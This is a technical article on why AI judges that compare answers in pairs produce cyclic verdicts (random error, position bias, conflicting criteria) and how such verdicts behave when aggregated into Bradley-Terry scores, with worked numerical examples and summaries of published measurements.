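# Aggregating Intransitive Pairwise AI Verdicts into Rankings and Reward Signals

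## Pairwise verdicts, cycles and what transitivity requires

An AI judge is a language model that compares two answers to the same prompt and reports which one is better. Developers use AI judges because human raters are slow and costly, and because open-ended answers, such as essays or advice, can't be marked by a program against an answer key. Since a single comparison provides little information, developers combine thousands of them, either into a ranking of models or into a numerical reward that another model learns to maximise during training. Both uses assume that the comparisons are consistent, but sometimes the judge picks A over B, B over C, and then C over A. No ordering of the three answers agrees with all three choices.

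### What the judge receives and returns

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their judge receives a question and two answers, and names the better answer or declares a tie. They also tried a judge that grades one answer at a time. This takes fewer judgments when there are many answers, since n answers make n(n−1)/2 pairs, but they expected absolute grades to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

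Later set-ups keep the pairwise form. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, show the judge a user's request and two responses without the names of the systems that wrote them. They ask "Which response better serves the user's request?", allow three sentences of justification, and require a last line that gives the verdict as A, B or tie. The verdict is then converted to a number for calculation. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, use 1 if the first answer wins, −1 if the second wins and 0 for a tie. Han and Kim score a win as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as a half. The average of Han and Kim's scores over many comparisons of one pair is the pair's win rate.

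Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. To guard against this position bias, careful studies show the judge every pair twice, with the order swapped, but they handle conflicting verdicts differently. Han and Kim follow the rule that Zheng and colleagues called conservative, under which an answer wins only if it wins in both orders, and any disagreement counts as a tie. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, average the two orders. They also use the probability that the judge model assigns to each answer's label instead of a written verdict, so every call yields a graded preference.

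A leaderboard compares models, so its verdicts range over many prompts. Han and Kim had five judges compare nine systems on 4,000 user requests and fitted a ranking to each judge's verdicts. In training, a model writes several answers to one prompt, the judge compares them, and the training procedure rewards those that do well. Feng and colleagues built a test set for each use. In the leaderboard set, the six answers to a question come from six models of clearly different ability. In the training set, all six come from a single model, and the judge has to separate answers of nearly equal quality.

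### Comparison graphs, circular triads and win-rate matrices

A pass is a set of verdicts, one on every pair of items. Its comparison graph has one node per item and, for each compared pair, an arrow from the preferred item to the other. A cycle is a path along the arrows that returns to its start. The smallest possible cycle has three items and is called a circular triad. Verdicts are transitive if their graph contains no cycle, and some ranking then agrees with all of them. A cycle rules out such a ranking because each item in it would have to rank above the next, and therefore above itself.

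If the judge compares every pair and declares no ties, a search for circular triads will detect any inconsistency. Suppose the judge prefers W to X, X to Y, Y to Z and Z to W. It must also have compared W and Y. If it prefers Y to W, then W, X and Y form a circular triad; if it prefers W to Y, then W, Y and Z do. Any longer cycle can be shortened in the same way until a circular triad remains. This can fail when the judge has skipped some pairs, because the verdict needed to shorten the cycle may be missing.

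Counting the triads takes no search at all. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classical formula of Kendall and Smith. If item i beats sᵢ of the n−1 others, then

circular triads = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ−1)/2.

The first term is the total number of triples. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others, so the sum counts the triples without a cycle, and the rest are circular.

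Ties can make verdicts impossible to reproduce in a ranking even when the graph has no cycle. If X ties with Y, Y ties with Z, and X beats Z, no ranking matches all three verdicts, even if it allows ties. Feng and colleagues count this as a fault in the judge. Someone who only wants an order that contradicts no win would not count it as a fault, because the order X, Y, Z meets that requirement.

A judge may return a different verdict when it repeats a comparison, so most data are tallies over many passes. In the win-rate matrix, the entry in row i and column j is the share of comparisons that i wins against j, and the two entries for a pair add up to 1. Drawing an arrow from the majority winner of each pair to the loser gives a second comparison graph, which can differ from all of the graphs produced by single passes.

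Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, distinguish between a judge's run-to-run inconsistency, its position bias, and the cycles in its preference graph. Only the cycles concern whether verdicts on different pairs are consistent with each other. A judge could return the same verdict on every repetition, in both presentation orders, and still choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

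### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

"The judge is transitive" can mean any of four things.

- **No cycle in single verdicts.** Every pass, taken by itself, agrees with some ranking.
- **Weak stochastic transitivity.** If X beats Y at least half the time and Y beats Z at least half the time, then X beats Z at least half the time. This is the definition in Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*. Where no pair splits exactly evenly, it means that the majorities contain no cycle.
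- **Strong stochastic transitivity.** Under the same premises, X beats Z at least as often as the larger of the other two win rates. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) also lists a moderate form, with the smaller of the two in place of the larger.
- **Additive log-odds.** The log-odds of a win rate p is the logarithm of p/(1−p). The log-odds of X over Z must equal those of X over Y plus those of Y over Z. Bradley-Terry scoring, which gives each item one number and treats differences between numbers as log-odds, assumes exactly this.

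Three items are enough to show how these differ. Suppose X beats Y in 20 of 30 comparisons, Y beats Z in 20 of 30, and only the result between X and Z varies.

| X beats Z in | Satisfied | Violated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 30 | no cycle in single verdicts (for the passes described next) | weak stochastic transitivity |
| 18 of 30 | weak stochastic transitivity | strong stochastic transitivity |
| 21 of 30 | strong stochastic transitivity | additive log-odds |
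| 24 of 30 | additive log-odds | none of the three conditions on win rates |

For the top row, suppose the judge makes 30 passes, ranking the items X, Y, Z in ten, Y, Z, X in ten, and Z, X, Y in ten. No single pass contains a cycle, but the majority verdicts do, because X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X in 20 passes each. Condorcet described this paradox for voters in the eighteenth century. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) proposes that something similar happens inside a single language model.

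The bottom row shows that the implication also fails in the other direction. A single score per item fits its win rates perfectly, but if the judge's verdicts are independent draws at those rates, one pass still produces a cycle with probability (2/3)(2/3)(1/5) + (1/3)(1/3)(4/5), or about 18 per cent. A cycle in one pass is therefore poor evidence against a single score. More generally, *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) states that choices drawn from a mixture of transitive rankings need not satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and that choices that satisfy it need not come from such a mixture.

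The other three conditions do nest, as *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) sets out. Every Bradley-Terry model satisfies the strong form, the strong form implies the moderate, and the moderate implies the weak.

When X beats Z in 18 of 30 comparisons, the ranking X, Y, Z agrees with every majority, so there is no cycle. But Z wins more often against X (12 times) than against Y (10 times), even though X ranks above Y. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) expresses as the requirement that the better of two items do at least as well as the other against every third item.

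If X beats Z in 21 of 30 comparisons, that oddity disappears. The odds of X over Y are 2 to 1, and so are the odds of Y over Z. Under Bradley-Terry, log-odds add, so odds multiply, and the predicted odds of X over Z are 4 to 1, or 24 wins in 30. The actual tally is three short, so no Bradley-Terry scores reproduce all three results. One score each for X, Y and Z could still fit them with a different curve from score differences to win rates.

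Shah and colleagues give a four-car example in which no curve relating score differences to win rates can fit the data. Car 1 beats car 2 in 6/8 of comparisons, car 3 beats car 4 in 5/8, car 1 beats car 3 in 7/8, and car 2 beats car 4 every time. If win rates never fall as score differences grow, the first two figures imply that the gap between cars 1 and 2 is larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. Rearranging that inequality makes the gap between cars 1 and 3 larger than the gap between cars 2 and 4, but the last two figures imply the opposite. A buyer could sensibly produce such data by always choosing the more economical car when the difference in fuel use is large and the more comfortable one when it is small.

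Accuracy is a weaker reason to assume additive log-odds than one might expect. Shah and colleagues prove that win rates can be estimated under strong stochastic transitivity alone with nearly the same error as under Bradley-Terry, although the best estimator is hard to compute. Assuming only weak stochastic transitivity, however, barely improves the worst-case error over assuming nothing.

Data from language models violate the stricter conditions even where the majority preferences contain no cycles. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 models. They found cycles on individual instructions but none among the model-level win rates, which still departed from what additive log-odds predict. Chawla and colleagues tested strong stochastic transitivity by having seven open-weight models choose between jokes, cities, isotopes and the victims in moral dilemmas. In nearly every combination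 of model and task, the violations were larger than noise around a single ordering would explain.

Averaging can also hide intransitivity. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, in twelve sets of pairs that varied the severity of the violations and the order of presentation. None of Gemini's twelve sets was compatible with a mixture of transitive rankings, but their average was. The task was moral choice, not grading answers, but averaging works the same way for any judge. A win-rate matrix can therefore be compatible with such a mixture even when the verdicts on each prompt, or in each presentation order, are not.

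### Four answers and six hundred verdicts

In this example, a judge compares four answers, A, B, C and D, to one prompt. It compares each of the six pairs 100 times, 50 in each presentation order, and declares no ties. Each entry below is the number of times the answer in the row beats the answer in the column.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 70 | 40 | 65 |
| **B** | 30 | – | 70 | 90 |
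| **C** | 60 | 30 | – | 80 |
| **D** | 35 | 10 | 20 | – |

The majorities make this graph:

```
              A
            ↗   ↘
       60 ↗       ↘ 70
        ↗           ↘
       C ←─── 70 ─── B

       A ─── 65 ──→ D
       B ─── 90 ──→ D
       C ─── 80 ──→ D
```

A, B and C each beat two opponents and D beats none, so the formula gives 4 − (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 1 circular triad. Because of that triad, every ranking contradicts at least one majority. Wherever D is placed, one of A, B and C must rank above the other two. Ranking A highest of the three contradicts C's majority over A, ranking B highest contradicts A's majority over B, and ranking C highest contradicts B's majority over C.

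The four triples in the example happen to fall at four different levels. The third column gives the result expected from the first two tallies if log-odds are additive.

| Triple | First two tallies | Predicted | Observed | Strictest condition on win rates that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A over B 70, B over C 70 | A over C 84 | 40 | none: the majorities form a cycle |
| A, B, D | A over B 70, B over D 90 | A over D 95 | 65 | weak stochastic transitivity |
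| C, A, D | C over A 60, A over D 65 | C over D 74 | 80 | strong stochastic transitivity |
| B, C, D | B over C 70, C over D 80 | B over D 90 | 90 | additive log-odds, to within one verdict |

In the second row, D belongs to no cycle and everyone would rank it last, but A's result against D still falls 30 verdicts short of what A's win over B and B's win over D imply. So removing the cycle would not make these data fit a single score.

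The tallies are also not enough to determine whether the judge ever contradicted itself within a pass. Six rankings would reproduce them exactly: A, B, C, D in 40 passes; B, D, C, A in 20; C, A, B, D in 20; B, C, D, A in 10; C, A, D, B in 5; and C, D, A, B in 5. A judge that gave these rankings would be transitive in every pass. If the verdicts were instead independent draws at the same win rates, about a third of the passes would contain a cycle among A, B and C. A judge with no preference between A and C would split 100 verdicts at least as unevenly as 60 to 40 about 6% of the time, so in real data of this size the cycle would also be open to some doubt.

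Taken at face value, the tallies allow three rankings that each contradict only one majority. A, B, C, D contradicts C's win over A; B, C, A, D contradicts A's win over B; and C, A, B, D contradicts B's win over C. Any method that ranks the four answers must produce one of these rankings, contradict more than one majority, or tie some answers, whether or not its designer considered cycles. Bradley-Terry fitting, Elo updates, win counting, sorting and reward construction do this in different ways, and all of them can return results that show no sign of a cycle. For each method, we therefore need to know which contradictions it resolves, by what rule, and whether its output shows that it did so.

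## Why AI judges produce cycles: noise, presentation order and conflicting criteria

An AI judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because it made a random error, because it favoured answers for their position in the prompt, or because it applied criteria that rank the three answers differently. The verdicts look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Repeating a comparison reduces random error and swapping the order of the answers offsets position bias, but neither changes a cycle that comes from the criteria.

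### Random error between close answers

If three answers are equally good and the judge picks the winner of each pair at random, the three verdicts can come out in eight equally likely ways. Two of these are cycles, so a quarter of such triples are circular on average. Four answers make six pairs and 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of verdicts, of which only 4! = 24 agree with a ranking. The other 40, or 62.5%, contain a cycle. With eight answers the share is above 99.9%. A reported cycle rate is therefore hard to interpret without the chance rate for the same number of answers.

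Cycles quickly become rarer as the answers differ more in quality, because a cycle requires at least one verdict against the true order, and such verdicts are common only when the gap is small. At the win rates of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5 considered earlier, about 18% of passes contain a cycle. If Bradley-Terry scores describe the judge and each of three answers beats the next nine times in ten, the odds that the first beats the third are 81 to 1, and only about 2% of passes contain a cycle.

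Part of the randomness arises because a language model draws each word from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their own verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker found that six small AI judges were less consistent when comparing school texts whose existing human ratings were closer. When GPT-5.4 mini judged which text was easier to read, it kept its verdict after the order was swapped in 96% of the pairs with the largest gaps in human ratings, but in only 66% of those with the smallest. These reversals reflect position bias as well as random error.

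### Position bias and what order switching repairs

Take a judge that always picks the answer it reads first. Its verdicts depend entirely on how someone arranged the pairs.

| Pairs as shown | Verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (A, B), (B, C), (C, A) | A over B, B over C, C over A | a cycle |
| (A, B), (B, C), (A, C) | A over B, B over C, A over C | the ranking A, B, C |

A judge that always picks the answer shown first can produce perfectly transitive verdicts that are unrelated to the quality of the answers. If a program works through a list and always shows the earlier item first, the judge's ranking will match the list order. If the program instead randomises the order within each pair, a quarter of the triples will be circular on average. A low cycle rate is therefore not evidence of a good judge unless the judge saw each pair in both orders.

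Real judges are only partly biased. A simple model adds a constant to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. If d is the log-odds of X over Y without bias and b is the bias, then

log-odds that X wins = d + b when X comes first, and d − b when X comes second.

Suppose that without position bias X would beat Y at odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time, and that being shown first multiplies an answer's odds by 8. X then wins 97% of the time when shown first (odds of 32 to 1) but only 33% of the time when shown second (4 to 8), so a judge that saw only the second order would usually prefer the worse answer. The average over both orders is 65%. In this model the better answer always averages above 50%, however strong the bias, so averaging removes any cycle caused only by the bias.

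The average doesn't restore the size of the preference, since 80% has become 65%. It also slightly disturbs the additivity of log-odds that Bradley-Terry scoring assumes. With the same bias, two steps at true odds of 2 to 1 each average to 57%, which would imply 64% for the two steps combined, but the actual average is 65%. A judge that chooses only by position averages exactly 50% on every pair, so averaging removes its cycles but can't produce a ranking. Averaging also doesn't remove preferences that don't depend on order, such as a preference for long answers.

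The conservative rule records a tie when the judge's verdicts in the two presentation orders disagree, and these ties create further transitivity violations. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that most violations under this rule involve ties. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 15.22% of the sets of four or five answers contained a violation. Adding up the judge's probabilities for a win, a loss and a tie across the two orders, then taking the most probable outcome, reduced the rate to 4.40%. This method works mostly by breaking ties, so the drop is weak evidence that the judge's underlying preferences were consistent. Both rates are per set, so they aren't comparable with rates per triple.

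Current judges vary widely in position bias. Norman and colleagues tested 21 of them on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' question set, and measured how far the first-shown answer's share of wins was from one half. The gap was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The large recent models were generally less biased.

A small average position bias can hide larger biases on individual questions, because those favouring the first answer offset those favouring the second. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports significant position effects on 24 of 29 questions for both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, although GPT-4.1-mini showed no significant overall preference for the first answer.

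A judge's position bias also depends on the task, so a developer who wants to know it has to measure it on the task at hand. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a modest 0.041 in the MT-Bench figures. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, and found 908 samples in which its verdict depended on the order. It chose the second-shown summary both times in 794 of these and the first-shown both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 order-dependent samples and favored one position much less strongly.

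### Conflicting criteria

A judge that makes no random errors and ignores presentation order can still produce a cycle among answers A, B and C if it compares each pair on accuracy, clarity and brevity and prefers whichever answer wins on at least two of the three.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. This is the same cycle as in the four-answer example, but the judge would return it in every pass and in both presentation orders. It is also Condorcet's paradox, with criteria in place of voters.

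Such rankings occur in real data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared language models on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, treating each performance measure as a voter. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and shortness of output, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and shortness of output. When they searched over sets of three such measures, they found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. The study involved no AI judges, so it shows that criteria often conflict in the way a cycle requires, but not that judges combine them by majority.

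Whether conflicting criteria can produce cycles depends on how the judge combines them. If the judge scored each answer on every criterion and added the scores with fixed weights, every answer would have one total and no cycle could arise. Choosing the answer that wins on most criteria can produce cycles because it ignores the size of each difference. A judge can also produce cycles by changing the weights from pair to pair, for example by focusing on accuracy when one answer contains an obvious mistake and on style otherwise.

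Even majority choice produces no cycles if the criteria are single-peaked, meaning that the answers can be placed on a line so that each criterion ranks one point highest and ranks answers lower the further they lie from it in either direction. For three answers, this requires that one of them is never ranked worst. The condition fails in the table above because each answer is worst on one criterion. Gordienko and colleagues found that the condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked.

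The evidence that AI judges change their criteria is suggestive at best. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) links intransitive judgments to search queries for which a document can be relevant in several ways. Feng and colleagues call the shifting of criteria "situational preference" and tested for it by having the judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair. With the rubric, verdicts that conflicted between the two presentation orders became 16.1% less frequent, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%.

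These figures support the explanation less than they appear to. Conflicts between the two presentation orders account for most of the changes needed, so a 16.1% drop in those conflicts would by itself reduce the number of changes by more than the reported 11.0%. The rubric seems to have made the verdict on each pair more stable without making verdicts on different pairs more consistent with each other. Xu and colleagues gave their judge a checklist for each instruction, and non-transitive cases fell only slightly, from 68 to 64.

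### How often cycles occur

Xu and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, though with two judges that are now several generations old, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They compared the outputs of three models at a time on 805 instructions. They chose each trio so that the gap between the first and second models on an existing leaderboard was either large or small, and likewise for the second and third, which gave four scenarios. They showed the judge each pair in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the preferences.

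Their main measure is the percentage of instructions on which the three preferences were non-transitive. They counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, so the percentage includes contradictory patterns of ties as well as cycles. They also reported results without this tie band, where almost all the non-transitive cases are cycles.

| Gap between first and second / second and third | GPT-4-Turbo | Without tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Without tie band |
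|---|---|---|---|---|
| large / large | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| large / small | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| small / large | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| small / small | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were most often non-transitive when all three models were close in quality, as random error and conflicting criteria would both predict. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of non-transitivity stayed at 21 to 23% however close the models were, but nearly all of this came from ties. Position affected at least one of its three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions, and averaging over the two orders pushed its preferences towards one half. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases then settled the small differences that remained. A preference for longer answers, for example, is transitive and so creates no cycles. Counting only cycles would make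 GPT-3.5-Turbo look about as reliable as GPT-4-Turbo.

A yes-or-no count also treats slight and severe violations alike. If the judge is certain of X over Y and of Y over Z, a preference of 0.49 for X over Z counts as a violation just as 0 does. Xu and colleagues therefore added a measure called soft deviation. For each pair in a trio, they predict the preference by adding the log-odds of the other two pairs. They then compare the prediction with the observed preference using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. The soft deviation is the average divergence over the three pairs.

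In the four-answer example, the predicted rates for A over B, B over C and A over C are 22%, 22% and 84%, while the observed rates are 70%, 70% and 40%. The soft deviation is about 0.12 with natural logarithms, out of a maximum of 0.69. Xu and colleagues obtained 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The measure rises whenever the log-odds are not additive, even without a cycle, which is why GPT-3.5-Turbo scores so badly despite having so few cycles.

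To isolate position bias, they called an instruction consistent if the judge favoured the same output in both orders for all three pairs, and ambiguous otherwise. Where all three models were close, GPT-4-Turbo was consistent on 217 instructions, of which 1 was non-transitive, and ambiguous on 588, of which 67 were non-transitive. Averaging over both orders produced 17 to 44% fewer non-transitive cases than showing each pair in one random order, with the smallest reduction where the models were closest. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, however, the number of cases rose slightly because averaging turned its position-driven choices into ties.

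Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason in writing before its verdict (chain of thought) had mixed effects. The number of consistent instructions rose from 217 to 301, but non-transitive cases more than doubled, from 68 to 153. Most of the additional cases involved near-ties, yet the count without the tie band also doubled, from 23 to 47. Xu and colleagues conclude that allowing the judge to declare ties increases non-transitivity further. Their figures support this only without the tie band, where the count rose from 47 to 92; with the band, it fell slightly, from 153 to 144.

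Feng and colleagues used newer judges. On their leaderboard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself on 7.2% of pairs when the answers were swapped, and GPT-5-Chat did so on 14.3%. On their training set, where one model wrote all six answers to each question, the rates were 25.0% and 43.6%. Each question has 15 pairs, and each contradictory pair requires at least one change to reach a consistent ranking. On the training set, contradictory pairs therefore account for 3.75 of the 4.08 changes needed per question for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 6.54 of the 6.70 for GPT-5-Chat. Conflicts between different pairs added very little, but the calculation can understate them because it settles each contradictory pair in whichever direction suits the ranking.

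*Pair Difficulty Matters* gives the most direct figures for judges released in 2026. GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 mini, two Ministral 3 models and two older Gemma models produced cycles in 0.0% of triples on both collections of school texts, though 3.6 to 29.3% of triples contained two ties and a win. The tie rule contributes to the zeros because it allows a cycle only if all three verdicts hold in both presentation orders. The percentages also move in steps of about 0.4 points, which suggests about 250 triples per judge and collection, too few to rule out a rate of 1%. All six judges are small. Norman and colleagues tested larger ones, but they measured agreement with people, repeatability and bias, not cycles.

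*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports higher rates for four somewhat older judges (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Mistral-Small-3.1). Each judge compared eight summaries of each document separately on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Averaged over documents, 0.8 to 4.1% of triples were circular, far below the 25% expected from random choices. But 33 to 67% of documents had at least one circular triple, depending on the judge and the criterion.

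The sample was only 30 documents, and the two ranges differ partly because each document's eight summaries form 56 triples. If a rate of 0.8% were spread evenly, about 36% of documents would contain a cycle, close to the 33% observed at that rate. Gupta and Kumar report enough calls for three repetitions of each pair in one order, but not enough to test the reverse order as well, so position bias may have raised or lowered all of these rates.

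### The argument that cycles are only noise

Many practitioners regard cycles as harmless. They assume that the answers have a true order, so every cycle contains at least one mistaken verdict. They also assume that the mistakes are independent and that the judge is right more often than wrong on each pair. Under these assumptions, repetition or averaging over many prompts would remove the cycles, and anyone who fits a ranking to enough verdicts could ignore them.

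Brocai and Becker add that the mistakes that cause most inconsistency do little harm to the ranking. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-likelihoods of a comparison's two possible outcomes differ by the score gap between the items, so reversing the verdict on a close pair barely changes the likelihood. In a simulation, they had all judges agree with human choices 60% of the time and varied only which pairs the judges disagreed on. Judges that disagreed on widely separated pairs recovered the human ranking much less well. Among their real judges, consistency on widely separated pairs had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the final ranking. The correlation for intransitivity was −0.61, which was not significant with only twelve data points.

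The first premise fails if the criteria conflict, because there may then be no true order to recover. Xu and colleagues take cycles that survive a swap of the presentation order as a sign that the judge's own criteria are intransitive. But among close models they found only one such case in 217 consistent instructions, and a single case could have almost any cause. The test may also miss such cycles, because instructions on which all three verdicts survive a swap tend to be those where the judge detects clear differences, while conflicting criteria should matter most where no answer is clearly better. So the data give little support to the idea that conflicting criteria often cause cycles, but they don't rule it out.

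More evidence counts against independence. Position bias pushes many verdicts in the same direction and doesn't fade with repetition. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced their own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95 but had the two largest position biases of all 21 judges. Feng and colleagues ran two small judges ten times and found that the share of contradictory pairs barely changed. Independent draws over 9,750 pairs at a single common rate would also give a stable share, but with at least five times the observed variance between runs for one judge and at least twice for the other. So some pairs were probably contradictory in most runs and others in almost none.

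The cycles Gupta and Kumar found are also unevenly distributed across documents. Mistral-Small's coherence verdicts were circular in 4.1% of triples on average. An even spread would put at least one cycle in about 90% of documents, but only half had one. In the worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were circular. Gupta and Kumar call the violations "sparse noise" in one place and deny that they are random noise in another, and the uneven distribution doesn't show which description is right.

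Independent errors would also cluster. One wrong verdict between the best and worst of eight otherwise well-ordered summaries creates six circular triads. And if the summaries of one document are nearly equal, the judge will choose at random on that document and few others. Random choices would make an average of 14 of the 56 triples circular, so 17 is about what a judge with no usable preference would produce. SummEval's summaries are almost all fluent, and Gupta and Kumar's largest share of documents with a cycle for a single judge was on fluency. Both facts fit the explanation that close answers cause cycles, although conflicting criteria could produce the same concentration.

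The direction of the cycles would be more informative than their number. If the verdicts came from Bradley-Terry scores with independent errors, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A would be exactly as likely as its reverse, because the odds of its three verdicts multiply to 1. At the win rates of the four-answer example, independent draws produce this cycle in 29% of passes and its reverse in 4%. An imbalance this large in real data would rule out noise around a single set of scores.

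Repeating the comparisons removes cycles only if the judge's errors vary between runs and the answers differ in quality. Suppose a judge prefers A to B with probability 2/3, B to C with probability 2/3, and A to C with probability 4/5. Taking the majority of three passes lowers the chance of a cycle from 18% to 12%, and 31 passes lower it to about 0.1%. If the three answers are equally good, the chance stays at 25% after any odd number of passes. A judge that runs at temperature 0 mostly repeats its mistakes, so further passes help little.

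The argument is therefore strongest for leaderboards, where developers average over thousands of prompts and both presentation orders, and where errors in comparing nearly equal systems do little harm. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and the compared systems converge. Close pairs are already typical in training.

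## Bradley-Terry scores fitted to cyclic verdicts

The most widely used way to turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking is to fit the Bradley-Terry model. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo first described it in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. If item i has score βᵢ, the model is

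P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item i a score βᵢ, and the log-odds that i beats j are βᵢ − βⱼ. These differences add up to zero around a cycle, because (βA − βB) + (βB − βC) + (βC − βA) = 0. They can't all be positive, so no set of scores can reproduce a cycle. But a program that fits the model to cyclic verdicts raises no error, and the ranking it returns looks like any other.

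### What the fit reproduces

Let nᵢⱼ be the number of comparisons between i and j, and wᵢⱼ the number that i wins. If the comparisons are independent, the log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

ℓ = Σ wᵢⱼ log P(i beats j), summed over all ordered pairs.

The fitted scores are the ones that maximise ℓ. Setting the derivative with respect to βᵢ to zero gives

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ P(i beats j).

The left side is the number of comparisons i won, and the right side is its expected number of wins under the model. At the optimum the two are equal for every item. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes a simple way to find such scores. With πᵢ = e^βᵢ, the method starts with any positive values and repeatedly replaces each πᵢ with i's observed wins divided by Σⱼ nᵢⱼ/(πᵢ + πⱼ) until the values stop changing.

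In a balanced design, where every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry ranking is the ranking by total wins, whatever the pattern of individual results. Suppose i has a higher score than k. The model then gives i a higher win rate than k against every other opponent and makes i the favourite when the two meet, so i's expected wins exceed k's. Since the fitted scores make each item's expected wins equal its observed wins, i must also have won more comparisons. By the same argument, items with equal scores have equal win totals. *Ranking Participants in Tournaments by means of Rating Functions* credits Stob (1985) with a general version of this result for tournaments in which everyone plays everyone else.

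In the four-answer example, A won 175 of its 300 comparisons, B won 190, C won 170 and D won 65. Dividing by the 100 comparisons per pair gives win totals of 1.75, 1.90, 1.70 and 0.65. Only score differences matter, so D's score can be set to 0. The other scores are then about 1.25 for A, 1.42 for B and 1.20 for C, which ranks the answers B, A, C, D.

| Pair | Judge's win rate | Fitted win rate |
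|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 46% |
| B over C | 70% | 55% |
| A over C | 40% | 51% |
| A over D | 65% | 78% |
| B over D | 90% | 80% |
| C over D | 80% | 77% |

The fit matches A's total wins because its errors against individual opponents cancel. It gives A 24 too few wins against B, 11 too many against C and 13 too many against D. The resulting ranking reverses two of the judge's majorities, A over B and C over A, although three other rankings reverse only one. Maximum likelihood is not designed to minimise the number of reversed majorities.

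B comes first because it has more total wins than A. A won 40 more of their direct comparisons (70 to 30), but B won 25 more than A against D (90 to 65) and 30 more against C.

### Why a cycle leaves no trace

Suppose we take 15 wins away from each step of the cycle. A now beats B 55 times instead of 70, B beats C 55 times instead of 70, and C beats A 45 times instead of 60. A loses 15 wins against B but gains 15 against C, so its total stays the same, as do the totals for B and C. The table shows this shift and a larger one, with the results against D unchanged.

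| A over B | B over C | C over A | Majorities among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 60 | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| 55 | 55 | 45 | the ranking A, B, C |
| 45 | 45 | 35 | B beats A, A beats C, C beats B |

All three sets of verdicts yield the same scores and, apart from the constant, the same maximum likelihood, because for a fixed design ℓ depends on the verdicts only through the win totals. Telling them apart requires comparing fitted and observed win rates pair by pair, as goodness-of-fit tests do. In the middle row, the majorities contain no cycle and agree with the ranking A, B, C, D, but Bradley-Terry still puts B first.

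This insensitivity to cycles follows from the model itself. Hamilton and colleagues retell a proof by Bühlmann and Huber (1963) that Bradley-Terry is the only model with independent comparisons and one score per item in which win totals contain all the information about the scores. Reversing each verdict in one round of a cycle leaves the win totals unchanged, so in such a model it must also leave the likelihood unchanged. That can happen only if the log-odds around every triple add up to zero, which is the Bradley-Terry assumption. Making cycles affect the scores therefore requires a different model or an estimation method other than maximum likelihood.

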